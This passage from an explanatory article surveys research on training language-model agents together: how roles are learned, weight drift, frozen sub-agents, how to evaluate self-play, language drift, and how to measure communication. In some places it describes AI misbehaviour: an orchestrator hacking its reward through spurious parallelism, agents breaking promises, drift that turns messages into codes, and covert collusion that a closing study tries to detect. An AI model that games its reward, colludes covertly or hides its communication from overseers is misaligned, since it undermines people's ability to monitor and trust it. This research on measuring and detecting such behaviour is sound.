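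At 0.6 billion parameters, removing the evaluator lowered accuracy from 39.5% to 34.3%. In 344 of the 408 episodes where the team recovered from a wrong first attempt, the evaluator stated the correct answer before the generator did. The evaluator was also solving problems, which a description of the team based on role names would have missed.

The voting aggregator learned something close to counting votes. Before training, the 1.7-billion-parameter aggregator scored 2.4 points below a rule that always picks the most common answer. After training with separate weights, it scored 0.5 points above that rule. When the voters split two to one, it chose the majority answer 89% of the time, up from 73%. Following the majority fails when two voters share a wrong answer and the third is correct. The trained aggregator chose the correct answer in 4 of 21 such cases, compared with 16 of 56 before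 training, although these numbers are small.

By step 330, the synthesizer was giving only a short answer in 39% of its outputs. When the workers had a clear most common answer, these short outputs repeated it in 536 of 538 cases. In its longer outputs, the synthesizer sometimes solved problems that every worker had failed, and it did so in 4.7% of episodes at step 280 and 13.7% at step 330. Over the same 50 steps, much of the problem-solving moved from the workers to the synthesizer. The workers' accuracy fell from 39.8% to 29.2%, but the team's fell only from 55.2% to 53.7%.

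One role can also develop bad habits that another role conceals. In one programming run, the workers stopped closing their code blocks, which would count as an error if their work were graded separately. The synthesizer closed its own block, so the team's reward did not penalise the omission.

### Why short outputs can dominate shared weights

In mathematics, the shared-weights teams usually learned more slowly than those with separate weights. Zeng and colleagues traced part of the difference to how the training software averages the loss, the quantity each update tries to reduce. The software averages first over the tokens within each output and then over outputs, so an aggregator's 100-token output counts as much as a voter's 2,500-token output. Each of the aggregator's tokens therefore has 25 times the weight of one of the voter's.

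A simplified calculation shows how large the effect can be. Suppose each token's gradient pulls the weights with a strength of 1, but all the pulls point in unrelated directions. They partly cancel, so the average of *n* pulls has a strength of about 1/√n. The aggregator's pull is then 1/√100 = 0.1, and each voter's is 1/√2500 = 0.02. The three voters' pulls also partly cancel, giving a combined strength of √3 × 0.02 ≈ 0.035. The aggregator's share of the gradient is

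0.1 / (0.1 + 0.035) ≈ 74%,

although it wrote one of the four outputs and about 1% of the text. If the software averaged over all tokens at once, the same assumptions would give the aggregator about 10%.

The measured gradient shares show the same pattern, though less neatly. In the 1.7-billion-parameter voting run on mathematics, the aggregator wrote 163 tokens on average and each voter wrote 2,241. The aggregator accounted for 76% to 90% of the gradient at the checkpoints sampled, compared with 25% if each output had contributed equally. On programming, where the aggregator averaged 832 tokens and each voter 875, the aggregator's share was 15% to 33%.

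This comparison alone doesn't show that the imbalance slows learning, because mathematics and programming differ in many other ways. Zeng and colleagues therefore trained the mathematics team again, multiplying each output's loss by its role's average length and rescaling the multipliers to average 1. They changed nothing else. The reweighted team needed 136 training steps to make 90% of the gain that both runs achieved, while the original needed 281. Early in training, reweighting closed 56% of the gap between the shared-weights voters and those with separate weights, so the imbalance appears to explain much, but not all, of the slow start.

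The reweighted team learned faster at first, peaking at 49.2% at step 190, but fell to 34.7% by step 300. The original shared team reached 48.6% at step 400 and stayed close to that level. Giving the voters more influence on the shared weights reproduced a problem that also occurs with separate weights.

### Why separate weights can drift

In the voting workflow with separate weights, the 1.7-billion-parameter team peaked at 50.9% at step 190 and fell to 40.7% by step 300. The four-billion-parameter team fell from 68.1% at step 100 to 54.9% at step 215.

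The cause appears to be partly the number of times the software updates each adapter. Each training step produces 64 × 8 = 512 outputs from the aggregator and 512 from each of the three voters. The software updates an adapter's weights once for every 512 outputs, so in each step it updates the aggregator's adapter once and the voters' shared adapter three times.

To see which role was changing, Zeng and colleagues measured each adapter on fixed sets of its own responses. The voters' entropy was 3.1 times its step-20 level at the 1.7-billion-parameter team's peak, and 12.3 times by step 290. The aggregator's had fallen by a fifth. The voters' output probabilities also changed more and more between checkpoints ten steps apart, as measured by KL divergence. In most of the declining runs with a parallel role (one played by several copies at once), that role's weights also kept moving in a more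 consistent direction than random updates would produce, which the study calls drift.

Separate grades for each role were further evidence that the decline came from the voters. Between steps 130 and 300, their accuracy fell from 39.3% to 32.4%, and the share of problems with at least one correct voter fell from 57.1% to 46.3%. The aggregator discarded an available correct answer less often, with the rate falling from 10.6% to 6.4% of episodes, so worse selection did not cause the decline.

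Entropy rose as accuracy fell, but the team reward, the workflow or the extra updates could have caused both. Separate runs varied these conditions. The table gives accuracy in per cent for 1.7-billion-parameter models. The shared-weights peak is higher here than in the earlier table because some runs continued beyond step 300.

| Version of the voting run | Peak accuracy (step) | Change by last checkpoint |
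|---|---|---|
| Separate weights, original | 50.9 (190) | −10.2 |
| Each voter rewarded for its own answer | 56.0 (190) | −8.3 |
| Generator trained without a workflow | 50.2 (170) | −7.4 |
| One voter update per training step | 60.9 (470) | −2.0 |
| Shared weights, original | 48.6 (400) | −0.9 |
| Shared weights, loss reweighted by length | 49.2 (190) | −14.5 |

Accuracy still declined when each voter earned its own reward, and when there was no team at all, so the decline requires neither the shared reward nor the workflow. Merging the three updates into one had a much larger effect, although the voters' adapter still learned from the same number of outputs per problem. At step 300 this team scored 54.2%, compared with 40.7% for the original, and its accuracy kept rising. The final drop of two points was not statistically significant.

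This is stronger evidence than the correlation with entropy because the experimenters changed how the software grouped outputs into updates and kept the model, task and reward the same. But they ran each control only once, so some of the difference could be due to chance. The merged run also ended after 500 updates to the voters' adapter, fewer than the 570 the original run had made by its peak, so a decline might still have come later. The experimenters claim only that merging delays the decline.

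The number of updates can't be the whole explanation either, because the original shared adapter received 1,800 updates without a clear decline. An evaluator-optimizer run with separate weights did decline late in training, although that workflow has no parallel role. None of the programming runs showed a comparable decline. The practical lesson for developers is to log entropy separately for each adapter.

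### When agents have to find their own roles

The agents in these workflows have different instructions, so one set of weights can learn to act as a voter in one call and an aggregator in the next. Learning different roles is harder when agents start with the same job and must divide the work themselves. *Training Small LLMs as Spatial Multi-Agent Policies* (Mao and Perrault, 2026) studies this problem with models of two to four billion parameters playing cooperative grid games. At each decision, an agent chooses from a menu of feasible actions, such as "clean dirt" at a given location, and a conventional program works out the movements. All agents learn from the team's total score.

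One of the games, Cleanup, has seven agents, a river and an orchard. Apples grow only while the river is clean enough. Eating an apple adds to the score and cleaning adds nothing directly, so a successful team needs some agents to clean while others eat. If all seven share an adapter, an update from one agent's successful cleaning also makes the other six more likely to clean, and an update from successful eating pushes the same weights the other way. The agents tend to behave alike as a result. If they all clean, nobody collects the apples, and if they all eat, the river gets too dirty for apples to grow.

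In tests of the best checkpoints in Cleanup, the team with a shared adapter averaged 0.10 apples per episode, and the team with one adapter per agent averaged 93.25. During training, the shared team occasionally reached about 55 apples before falling back. In Overcooked, a cooking game for two agents, the shared team made 2.25 deliveries and the team with separate adapters made 6.80. The difference was much smaller in Commons Harvest, where agents don't need distinct roles: the shared team collected 90.44 apples and the separate team 95.68. This pattern supports the explanation that agents sharing an adapter have trouble learning distinct roles, although each comparison used only one training seed. A shared policy could in principle learn different roles from the agent's number and position in the prompt, but in Cleanup it did not do so reliably.

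To measure specialization, Mao and Perrault counted the apples each agent ate, mapped where it went and tallied its actions. In Cleanup with separate adapters, three agents ate about 57 to 60 apples each and stayed near the orchard. Three others ate none and stayed by the river, and the seventh barely moved. With a shared adapter, the counts were nearly uniform. The individual counts need some caution because three agents eating 57 apples each would total 171, far above the reported team average of about 93, and Mao and Perrault do not explain the discrepancy. They also checked which agents took which roles in only one seed.

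Agents with separate adapters did not always specialize. In another version, each agent wrote its action as free-form structured text instead of choosing from a menu. That team averaged 59.70 apples, with large differences between episodes. All seven agents ate apples, and the one that ate the most changed from episode to episode.

In Overcooked, agents earned high reward without cooperating. In one kitchen, each cook can reach everything needed to make soup. After training, one cook chose to load onions about 69% of the time and also did the later stages, while its partner chose to wait 72% of the time. They never passed anything to each other. When each cook played alone, one made four deliveries and the other made two, so both had learned to do the whole job without a partner.

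A second kitchen has the ingredients on one side and the pots and serving window on the other, so no delivery is possible without passing ingredients across. The trained pair averaged 7.57 deliveries there, and each cook alone made none. Reward in this kitchen is therefore evidence of cooperation, unlike the same number of deliveries in the first kitchen.

In Commons Harvest, the score understated how much training changed the agents' behavior. Apples grow on six patches, and a patch dies permanently once agents eat its last apple. Training raised the harvest from 76.73 to 98.29 apples in one evaluation. The untrained agents had destroyed all six patches by about halfway through the episode, but the trained agents still had about 2.5 patches on average at the end. Roughly two agents harvested while the rest waited.

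These audits compare agents before and after training, so they don't show when the roles formed or whether agents swapped them along the way.

### Freezing some of the team

Developers can avoid some of these problems by training only one member of the team. *Kimi K2.5* (2026) describes a system in which an orchestrator divides a task among sub-agents that work in parallel. Reinforcement learning updates only the orchestrator. The sub-agents are frozen copies of earlier checkpoints, and training treats their outputs as observations, like the results of a software tool. A correct final answer therefore can't reinforce a sub-agent's mistake, and the sub-agents' weights can't drift. Kimi's *K2.6 Agent Swarm [Beta]* describes the same choice for a later model.

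The orchestrator can still learn bad habits. It may do all the work itself, which the Kimi Team calls serial collapse. Or it may create many sub-agents without dividing the task in any useful way, which the team calls spurious parallelism and treats as reward hacking. To discourage both, it used the reward

r = λ₁ r_parallel + λ₂ r_finish + r_perf,

where r_parallel rewards creating sub-agents, r_finish rewards subtasks that the sub-agents complete, and r_perf scores the final result. The team reduced λ₁ and λ₂ to zero over the course of training, so that only the result counted in the end. The level of parallelism rose during training along with accuracy, but a rise while λ₁ was above zero could partly reflect the bonus itself.

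Limits on episode length also favoured dividing work usefully among sub-agents, because they count the orchestrator's steps plus only those of the slowest sub-agent in each parallel group. If the orchestrator takes one step to create three sub-agents that need 4, 6 and 10 steps, the stage counts as 11 steps instead of 21. Adding a fourth sub-agent lowers the count only if it shortens the longest job.

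On broad search tasks, the system scored 79.0% on a measure of how complete and accurate its results were, compared with 72.8% for a single agent, and finished up to 4.5 times as fast. This comparison doesn't show whether training the sub-agents too would have worked better. Frozen agents can't adapt to their partners the way the generator in the evaluator-optimizer did when it learned to finish its work on later turns.

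Freezing the sub-agents makes changes in the orchestrator easier to follow, as long as the same sub-agents are used throughout training. The Kimi Team started with small sub-agents and later switched to larger ones. An orchestrator could start delegating more because the new sub-agents were more capable, and only tests with the same sub-agents would distinguish this from a change the orchestrator had learned.

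## Self-play and opponents that keep changing

Frozen partners give observers a fixed standard for measuring how the learner changes. Self-play has no such standard, because every update to the agent also updates its opponent. *SPIRAL* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2025) trained language models by self-play on text games. The average win rate against Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash rose from 12.5% before training to 66.7% at step 384. The model's win rate against its own copy from 16 steps earlier showed almost none of this improvement, at 52.3% at step 16, 51.7% at step 128 and 50.9% at step 384.

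The figures near 50% follow from the set-up. A policy that plays against itself, taking each seat equally often, must win as often as it loses. If a share *d* of games are draws, its win rate is (1 − d)/2, however well it plays. A copy from 16 steps earlier is nearly the same player, so the policy's win rate against that copy stays close to this value.

Splitting self-play games by seat can reveal a change that doesn't show in the average win rate. In *SPIRAL*, the first player won 42.7% of self-play games at step 0 and 62.4% at step 400. The model had become either better at using the first move or worse at responding to it.

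### Progress that goes in a circle

A win rate clearly above 50% against the previous checkpoint doesn't prove progress either. Suppose an agent learning rock-paper-scissors always plays rock at step 100, paper at step 200, and scissors at step 300. Each checkpoint wins every game against the one before, but the step-300 agent loses every game to the step-100 agent. If training continues in the same way, the agent will return to rock and appear to improve again.

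This relation is non-transitive because B beats A and C beats B, but C does not beat A. Non-transitivity also occurs among strong programs in complicated games. *Re-evaluating Evaluation* (Balduzzi, Tuyls and colleagues, 2018) describes a cycle among two versions of the Go program AlphaGo and an older program, Zen. The version with a value network beat the version with a policy network in 70% of games, the policy-network version beat Zen in every game, and Zen beat the value-network version in 60% of games. *JiangJun* (2023) reports a non-transitive example among checkpoints from a single training run of a program that learned Chinese chess.

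*Real World Games Look Like Spinning Tops* (2020), by Czarnecki and colleagues, uses the shape of a spinning top to describe where to expect cycles. Height represents transitive strength, meaning that players higher up generally beat players lower down. Width represents the room for cycles among players of similar strength. The top is widest in the middle, so an agent of middling skill can change strategy many times without getting stronger. Czarnecki and colleagues found this shape in all nine real games they analysed. Their hypothesis concerns two-player zero-sum games, in which one side's gain is the other's loss, so it may not apply to a negotiation among seven players.

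### What a single rating leaves out

Developers often summarise many matches with an Elo rating, a system devised for chess. It gives player *i* one number, r_i, and predicts

P(i beats j) = 1 / (1 + 10^((r_j − r_i)/400)).

Under this formula, odds multiply along a chain of players. If B beats A at odds of 2 to 1, B's rating is about 120 points higher. If C beats B at the same odds, C is about 240 points above A and should beat A at odds of 4 to 1, or 80% of the time.

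Small advantages can therefore add up. If each version of a model beat the version from 16 steps earlier 52% of the time, and strength were transitive, then after 24 such intervals the model would beat the original about 87% of the time. If the gains were cyclic, it might be no better than the original. Matches between successive versions would show the same 52% win rate in both cases.

Now suppose C loses to A two times out of three. A developer who tests each checkpoint only against its predecessor would still see ratings of 0, 120 and 240, and would predict that C beats A 80% of the time instead of 33%. Including the match between A and C makes all three ratings equal, because each checkpoint has one favourable pairing and one unfavourable one. Elo then wrongly predicts 50% for every match. In the Go example, Elo picked the wrong favourite in two of the three pairings.

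Balduzzi and colleagues give a test for whether one number per player is enough. For every three players, the odds of A over B, B over C and C over A must multiply to 1. In the example all three are 1/2, so the product is 1/8. If the first two odds stayed the same, C would have to beat A at 4 to 1 for the checkpoints to pass.

When the test fails, they split the table of results into a transitive part and a cyclic part. The transitive part is each player's average log-odds against all the others, which is essentially what Elo measures. The cyclic part is what those averages don't explain, which in rock-paper-scissors is the whole table.

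Their multidimensional Elo keeps some of the cyclic part. In its simplest version, each player has a rating and a point (x_i, y_i) on a plane, and the predicted log-odds of *i* beating *j* are

r_i − r_j + x_i y_j − y_i x_j.

If paper, rock and scissors are equally spaced around a circle in that order, the last two terms favour paper over rock, rock over scissors, and scissors over paper. For the three Go programs, this version predicted the right favourite every time.

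Averages also depend on which opponents are in the pool. *Game Theoretic Rating in N-player general-sum games with Equilibria* (2022) points out that the simplest rating, a mean over all opponents, amounts to assuming that the agent is equally likely to meet each of them. If a second copy of rock is added to a pool of rock, paper and scissors, paper wins two of its three pairings and scissors wins only one, although no player's strategy has changed. Saved checkpoints create the same problem, because those saved while the policy barely changes are near-copies of each other.

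Nash averaging, the other method in *Re-evaluating Evaluation*, avoids this by weighting opponents according to a game based on the results table. Two imaginary players each choose an agent from the pool, and the method finds a mixture of choices that neither player could improve on. With two copies of rock, each copy gets a weight of one-sixth, and paper and scissors get one-third each, so all the agents score equally again.

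*Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026), a survey, likewise recommends testing agents against a population when strategies may cycle. These methods only measure who wins, so a developer who wants to know whether an agent has started breaking promises also needs to record how it behaves in each pairing.

### Separating the agent from its opponents

A cross-play matrix separates changes in the agent from changes in its opponents. Each row is a checkpoint of the agent, each column is a checkpoint of the opponents, and each cell holds the rate of some behaviour when the two interact. The training log covers only the diagonal, where both checkpoints come from the same training step.

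Suppose that betrayals, meaning attacks on a player to whom the agent has promised peace, rise from 10% of games early in training to 30% late in training. An evaluator runs the two missing pairings and gets these hypothetical rates:

| | Old opponents | New opponents |
|---|---|---|
| Old agent | 10% | 22% |
| New agent | 14% | 30% |

Replacing the agent first raises the rate from 10% to 14%, and replacing the opponents then raises it to 30%. In this order, the agent accounts for 4 points of the increase and the opponents for 16. Replacing the opponents first raises the rate from 10% to 22%, and replacing the agent then raises it to 30%, so the agent accounts for 8 points and the opponents for 12.

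Neither ordering is more correct. They differ because changing both the agent and the opponents produces a rise of 20 points, which is 4 more than the sum of their separate effects (4 + 12 = 16). Averaging the orderings gives 6 points to the agent and 14 to the opponents, splitting the extra 4 points equally. This is a fair convention, but it can hide how much the effect of each change depends on the other. If both mixed pairings had stayed at 10%, the average would credit each side with 10 points, although neither change had any effect alone. Evaluators should therefore report all four cells.

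An agent's behavior can change entirely because its opponents changed. *How a Cooperative-Override Circuit Suppresses Nash Play in Large Language Models* (2026) paired language models in the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player gains by defecting but both do better if both cooperate. The study involved no training, so the models' weights stayed fixed. The larger models cooperated every time with copies of themselves and with each other, but when they were paired with an eight-billion-parameter model, both sides ended up defecting.

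The split shows which side's replacement changed the rate, but not how. New opponents might provoke more betrayals, or they might accept more promises, giving the agent more chances to break one. Counting betrayals per promise as well as per game helps distinguish these two explanations. Mixed pairings can also put an agent in situations it never met in training, as when an old agent reads messages in a style that developed later.

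Detecting small effects takes many games. With 128 independent games per cell, the agent's 4-point share on the first ordering has a 95% margin of about 8 points either way. Shrinking the margin to 2 points takes roughly 2,000 games per cell, or 8,000 for this small table. A full matrix of ten checkpoints at that precision would take 200,000 games.

### Strategies in earlier game-playing agents

Researchers tracked agents' strategies through multi-agent training before they trained language models this way. In *Emergent Tool Use From Multi-Agent Autocurricula*, a 2019 OpenAI study, Baker, Kanitscheider and colleagues trained simulated agents to play hide-and-seek in a space with movable boxes and ramps. Hiders scored 1 while all of them were out of sight and −1 otherwise, and seekers scored the opposite. Agents received no direct reward for using the boxes or ramps.

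The agents first learned to run and chase. After about 25 million episodes, the hiders began building shelters from boxes. Another 75 million episodes later, the seekers learned to use ramps to climb in, and within 10 million more, the hiders were locking the ramps at the edge of the play area. The researchers expected this to be the last stage. But by 380 million episodes, the seekers had learned to climb from a locked ramp onto a box and ride the box to the shelter, which the physics of the simulation allowed. The hiders responded by locking every box before building their shelter.

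Baker and colleagues tracked these stages by measuring how far boxes and ramps moved and how many the agents locked, before and after the seekers' release. Shelter-building showed up clearly as a large rise in box movement during preparation, but box-riding produced only a slight rise later in the game. Reward could not replace these measurements. The hiders' reward kept falling after they discovered the last defence, probably because teams of one or two often lacked the time to lock all the boxes.

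Baker and colleagues also tested what the agents had learned on separate tasks that don't depend on the current opponent, including navigation, construction and object permanence (knowing that a hidden object still exists). On several tasks, agents trained in hide-and-seek learned faster or performed better by the end of training than agents trained from scratch or with rewards for exploration. The differences were modest, which the researchers attribute to the agents' skills being entangled with one another and hard to adapt.

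In *Visualizing the Evolution of Multi-agent Game-playing Behaviors*, Agarwal, Latif and colleagues (2022) held the opponent fixed instead. They retrained a team for Pommerman, a game in which two pairs of agents try to blow each other up, and saved it every 1,000 epochs (rounds of training) up to 12,000. Each saved team played 50 matches against the same tree-search program, which had won a 2018 competition. Scripts counted instances of thirteen predefined behaviours in the 600 matches, such as agents dropping bombs, killing themselves and picking up items that an opponent had uncovered.

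The fixed program won most matches throughout, so the results showed little development. But counts of the learners' behavior showed that idle periods became less common up to epoch 7,000 and then more common again. The learners also idled more when they dropped fewer bombs, with a correlation of −0.812.

Agarwal and colleagues suggest using such correlations to revise the reward, but they are weak evidence of causation. Thirteen behaviours and three match outcomes make 120 pairs, of which about six would pass a 5% significance test by chance. Two behaviours that both drift during training will also correlate even if neither affects the other. The analysis also misses any behaviour that isn't among the thirteen.

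### What *SPIRAL* measured in language models

*SPIRAL* applies self-play to three short games: TicTacToe, Kuhn Poker and Simple Negotiation. In Kuhn Poker, each player holds one of three cards and decides whether to bet, call or fold. In Simple Negotiation, two players propose trades of goods that they value differently, and each player's valuations are private. The same model plays both sides, receiving a reward of 1 for the winning side, −1 for the losing side and 0 for each side in a draw. Training lasted 400 steps.

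One seat may be easier to win from than another, so Liu and colleagues keep a running average return for each seat in each game and subtract it from the result. If a win scores 1 and a loss −1, a first player who wins 62.4% of games and loses the rest has an average return of about 0.25. A win then has an advantage of 0.75 from the first seat and 1.25 from the second.

Without this correction, the model's written reasoning shrank from about 2,000 characters to almost nothing, and its mathematics score fell from 35% to 12%. The overall self-play win rate could not have shown this decline, because both players stopped writing out their reasoning together.

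For comparison, Liu and colleagues trained other models against fixed opponents. One model's win rate against Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite rose from zero at step 16 to 62.5% at step 384. However, a four-billion-parameter model trained on Kuhn Poker against that opponent averaged 33.4% on eight reasoning benchmarks, down from 34.0% before training. Self-play on the same game raised the average to 43.4%, and self-play on all three games raised it to 44.5%.

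Liu and colleagues conclude that the model trained against a fixed opponent learned to exploit that opponent's weaknesses, while self-play kept posing new challenges. They cite the two win-rate curves as confirmation, but both curves have other possible explanations. The rising win rate against the fixed opponent could reflect general skill, and a model that had stopped learning would also win about 50% of its self-play games. The benchmark scores are better evidence, though they measure mathematics and general reasoning, not how well either model plays unfamiliar opponents.

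How much the model improved at the games themselves is uncertain. One set of figures against Gemini 2.0 Flash reaches 67.4% at step 400, but another comparison with the same opponent and games averages 47.1% after training, up from 18.2%. Liu and colleagues don't reconcile the two. The Kuhn Poker percentages in the first set are all multiples of one-sixteenth, which suggests only 16 games per figure and a margin of error of more than 20 points.

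Some of the gain probably came from learning to play at a basic level. The untrained model won less often than a random player in both TicTacToe (17.5% vs. 24.5%) and Kuhn Poker (21.5% vs. 31.3%). Its self-play games lasted 1.69 moves on average. Completing a line in TicTacToe takes at least five moves, so many games must have ended some other way, perhaps through illegal moves. By step 400, the average had risen to 9.55 moves.

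Liu and colleagues examined checkpoints from steps 0, 128 and 400 to see how the reasoning changed. They had GPT-4.1 propose recurring patterns in the written reasoning, then count them in 290 Kuhn Poker games and 46,792 attempts at mathematics problems. The three main patterns all became more common in the games. Late in training, the model worked through cases one by one in 72% of game records, calculated expected values in 78%, and looked for regularities, such as an opponent who always bets, in 35%. The corresponding rates in mathematics were 71%, 28% and 45%.

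These counts show a change that a reward curve would not. But the game sample consisted mainly of wins, so it provides less evidence of how the model reasoned when it lost. Similar rates in poker and mathematics also do not establish that the model carried a habit from one to the other, since working through cases is common in mathematics. A stronger test would be to suppress the habit in the trained model and check whether the mathematics gain disappeared.

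### Successors with more games

*GAMESMITH* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) extends the approach by having a language model write new games. It adds 26 games to the original three and varies the rules, board sizes and wording of each, for 336 variants in all. The model being trained first learns from games played by a larger model, then trains by self-play for 200 steps.

The study tracks scores on 13 reasoning benchmarks at seven checkpoints during self-play. In one run on the new games, which used *SPIRAL*'s method of averaging returns, the benchmark score fell below its starting level by step 40 and recovered only near the end.

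The study also reports draw rates, which show a change that equal win rates don't. When a four-billion-parameter model trained on the three original games, draws rose from 7.1% of games in the first 20 steps to 25.0% in the last 20. Li and colleagues interpret this as the model learning to play a small set of games to a draw. With the new games and their own method of averaging returns, draws fell from 7.4% to 5.3%. A draw rate alone doesn't distinguish two skilful players from two passive ones.

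They measured playing strength on 54 unseen variants against a fixed opponent, Qwen3-4B-Instruct. The model trained on the new games won 39.7% of best-of-three series before self-play and 42.5% at its selected checkpoint. The model trained on the original games went from 26.7% to 33.5%, so most of the difference between the two existed before self-play began. Illegal moves also count as losses, and the model trained on the original games lost a quarter of its grid games by making illegal moves or exceeding the length limit. The evaluation covers one checkpoint per self-play run and doesn't count strategies or match successive checkpoints against each other, so it can't show whether play improved steadily or cycled through the same strategies.

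*SPADE* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) trains one model both to write small programs that serve as training environments and to solve them, so the tasks act as the changing opponent. The reward for designing a task is the solver's score with a hint minus its score without one. A task that the solver completes 80% of the time with the hint and 30% without it gives a reward of 0.5, while a trivial or impossible task gives zero.

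In examples from one run, the tasks shifted between steps 0 and 384 towards longer interactions in which later moves depend on earlier ones. The solver's success rate during training is therefore as hard to interpret as a self-play win rate, since a flat curve could mean that the solver improved as the tasks became harder. *SPADE* uses held-out benchmarks as a fixed comparison. Because its environments are programs, an evaluator could also save them and build a cross-play matrix, with solver checkpoints as rows and environments from different training steps as columns.

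## How the language between agents changes

Agents that learn together can adapt to each other's words as well as strategies. Suppose a speaker knows which of two doors is safe, and both agents earn a reward if the listener opens that door. They can earn the reward every time if both use "left" and "right" in the ordinary way, or if both swap the two words.

The same holds for any vocabulary. Let *m* be the speaker's message in situation *o*, and let r(m) be the listener's response. If the speaker sends f(m) instead, where *f* is any one-to-one substitution, a listener that reverses the substitution earns exactly the same reward:

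R(o, r(f⁻¹(f(m)))) = R(o, r(m)).

Language models start out using words with their ordinary meanings because they learned from human text, but a reward that depends only on the outcome doesn't keep those meanings in place. Researchers use the term "language drift" for the resulting movement away from human usage, which can happen without any attempt at secrecy.

### Early negotiators and translators

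In *Deal or No Deal?*, Lewis, Yarats and colleagues (2017) trained small neural networks to bargain over books, hats and balls. Each negotiator had private values for the items, and both scored zero if they failed to agree. The researchers first trained the networks to imitate 5,808 dialogues between people, then used reinforcement learning. When they updated both negotiators during reinforcement learning, the language diverged from human usage, though they don't report by how much. They therefore froze one negotiator after the imitation stage and gave the other one update on human dialogues after every four reinforcement learning updates.

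Lewis and colleagues checked the language by measuring perplexity on messages written by people. Perplexity is the exponential of the average negative log-probability per token, so a value of 5 means the model is as uncertain as if it were choosing among five equally likely tokens. Perplexity rose only from 5.47 to 5.86, and they point out that some of the rise may reflect different bargaining choices rather than worse English.

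Training raised the negotiator's average score against its frozen partner from 5.4 to 7.1 out of 10. Against people, its score fell from 4.7 to 4.3, and the share of negotiations that ended in agreement fell from 76.5% to 67.3%, even though the remedy had kept its English readable. The trained negotiator tended to rephrase the same demand every turn, which worked better on the frozen partner than on people.

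*Countering Language Drift via Visual Grounding* (Lee, Cho and Kiela, 2019) measures drift directly in a translation game. One agent translates a French sentence into English, and another translates that English into German. The reward depends only on the German. The dataset also contains a human English translation of each sentence, so the researchers could score both the English and the German with BLEU, which measures overlap with a human translation on a scale from 0 to 100.

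| Training | English BLEU | German BLEU |
|---|---|---|
| Before training together | 27.18 | 16.30 |
| English writer frozen, German writer trained | 27.18 | 22.37 |
| Both trained on the German reward | 12.38 | 24.51 |
| Fluency reward added | 21.63 | 26.88 |
| Fluency and picture rewards added | 23.65 | 27.87 |

When the agents were rewarded only for the German, the English score fell by more than half while the German improved. One English message about an old man in a black jacket began "a old teaching black watching on the table" and then repeated "table" several times. The second agent still produced German for "an older man", but it changed his jacket to a shirt.

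The fluency reward came from a separate language model, which scored how probable each message was as English. The picture reward measured how well the message matched a photograph that the original sentence described. Together, the two rewards removed most of the drift, but the picture reward requires a suitable image for every message, and few negotiations would have those images.

In *Countering Language Drift with Seeded Iterated Learning*, Lu, Singhal and colleagues (2020) use a remedy for language drift that needs no pictures. They copy the current speaker, called the student, to make a teacher, and train the teacher on the task for a limited time. The teacher then writes a set of messages, and the student learns to imitate them. They copy the improved student to make the next teacher, and repeat the process. Because the student imitates each teacher only briefly, it tends to pick up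 the regular patterns in the teacher's language and miss the oddities.

In the same translation game, ordinary joint training raised the German score by 11.32 points and lowered the English score by 10.2. Seeded iterated learning raised the German score by 12.6 points and kept the English score at its starting level. These experiments trained the speaker by passing gradients back through the listener instead of using reinforcement learning. This method still optimises only the task.

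The protection lasted only as long as the procedure continued. When the researchers stopped it after 20,000, 40,000 or 60,000 steps and went back to ordinary training, the English score dropped sharply while the German score kept improving. *Supervised Seeded Iterated Learning for Interactive Language Learning* (Lu, Singhal and colleagues, 2020), a follow-up by the same team, also found that speakers trained with the procedure gave lower probability to real human translations than speakers that kept training on human text.

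### Fluency, meaning and effect

Agents' messages can become less fluent, stay fluent but change meaning, or stop affecting the listener. These changes can occur separately, so a test for one may miss the others.

A separate language model can detect a loss of fluency, as in the translation experiments, because it assigns garbled text a low probability. It would not detect that agents had swapped "left" and "right". Lee and colleagues illustrate the problem with a speaker that is meant to convey "2 elephants and 1 lion" but sends a grammatical sentence about democracy. In their experiments, agents trained with only the fluency reward produced text that the language model rated as slightly more probable than text from agents trained with both rewards, but that was further in meaning from the human translations.

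Detecting a change in meaning requires an independent record of what the speaker meant. In one run without the extra rewards, the English writer used "punk" for "child" in 15 of the 35 sentences where the human translation had "child". Nothing in the training data linked the two words, so the agents must have developed the usage together. Lu and colleagues tested meaning by giving each English message to a program that had to pick the matching picture out of 20.

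In the translation game, the German writer sees only the English message, so a good translation proves that it uses the message. A Diplomacy player sees the board as well as its messages, so it could ignore the messages. The survey *Emergent Multi-Agent Communication in the Deep Learning Era* (2020) recommends first asking whether agents in such environments use their messages at all.

### Signalling without being heeded

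*On the Pitfalls of Measuring Emergent Communication* (Lowe, Foerster and colleagues, 2019) distinguishes two senses of "communicating". An agent shows *positive signalling* if its messages are statistically related to what it observes or does, and *positive listening* if another agent's message changes its behaviour.

Suppose two agents play the same game 100 times. The speaker announces a direction, and then both agents move:

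| Message | Speaker goes left | Speaker goes right | Listener goes left | Listener goes right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "I'll go left" | 45 | 5 | 30 | 20 |
| "I'll go right" | 5 | 45 | 30 | 20 |

The speaker does what it announced in 90 games, so its messages are informative. The listener goes left 60% of the time whichever message it receives. A measure called speaker consistency expresses the speaker's half of the table as one number, the mutual information between message *m* and action *a*:

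SC = Σ p(a, m) log [p(a, m) / (p(a) p(m))].

This is 0.368 for the speaker, where 0 means no relation and 0.693 is the maximum for two equally common messages. The same formula applied to the listener's actions gives 0.

Frequencies are less reliable when the situation varies between games. A listener may follow the speaker in some games and avoid it in others, so the two responses cancel out in the table. Frequencies can also suggest influence where there is none, because when both agents see the same payoffs, the listener's move may match the message even though the listener never used it. Lowe and colleagues therefore hold the situation fixed, substitute different messages, and compare the listener's action probabilities. They call this measure the causal influence of communication.

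Researchers tested small neural networks on games whose payoffs changed every round. In the smallest games, speaker consistency, which measures how closely an agent's messages track its own actions, was 0.202. It was still 0.198 when the researchers replaced every message with a random one before the other agent saw it, so helping the listener could not explain why the signalling developed. In 89% of these games, changing the message had almost no effect on the other agent's action.

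The signalling was a by-product of the network's design. The same layers produced the message and the move, and speaker consistency fell to 0.028 when the researchers used separate networks for the two. A language model also uses the same weights to write messages and choose moves, so its messages could reveal its plans even if no other agent benefits from reading them.

Zeng and colleagues replaced the evaluator with automatic extra turns, which partly tests whether the generator uses the evaluator's comments. The 1.7-billion-parameter generator did about as well without them, so the comments seem to have added little beyond the chance to continue.

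### Comparing a partner with an outsider

*Detecting Covert Collusion between AI Agents through Partner-Outsider Positive Listening* (Denamganaï, October 2026) applies positive listening to collusion, on the premise that a private code should matter only to the agent that knows it. The test rewords a message while keeping its meaning, then measures how much the intended partner's actions change. It repeats the measurement with an outsider, a fresh copy of the same model that gets the partner's role and the public history but not the partner's private instructions or notes.

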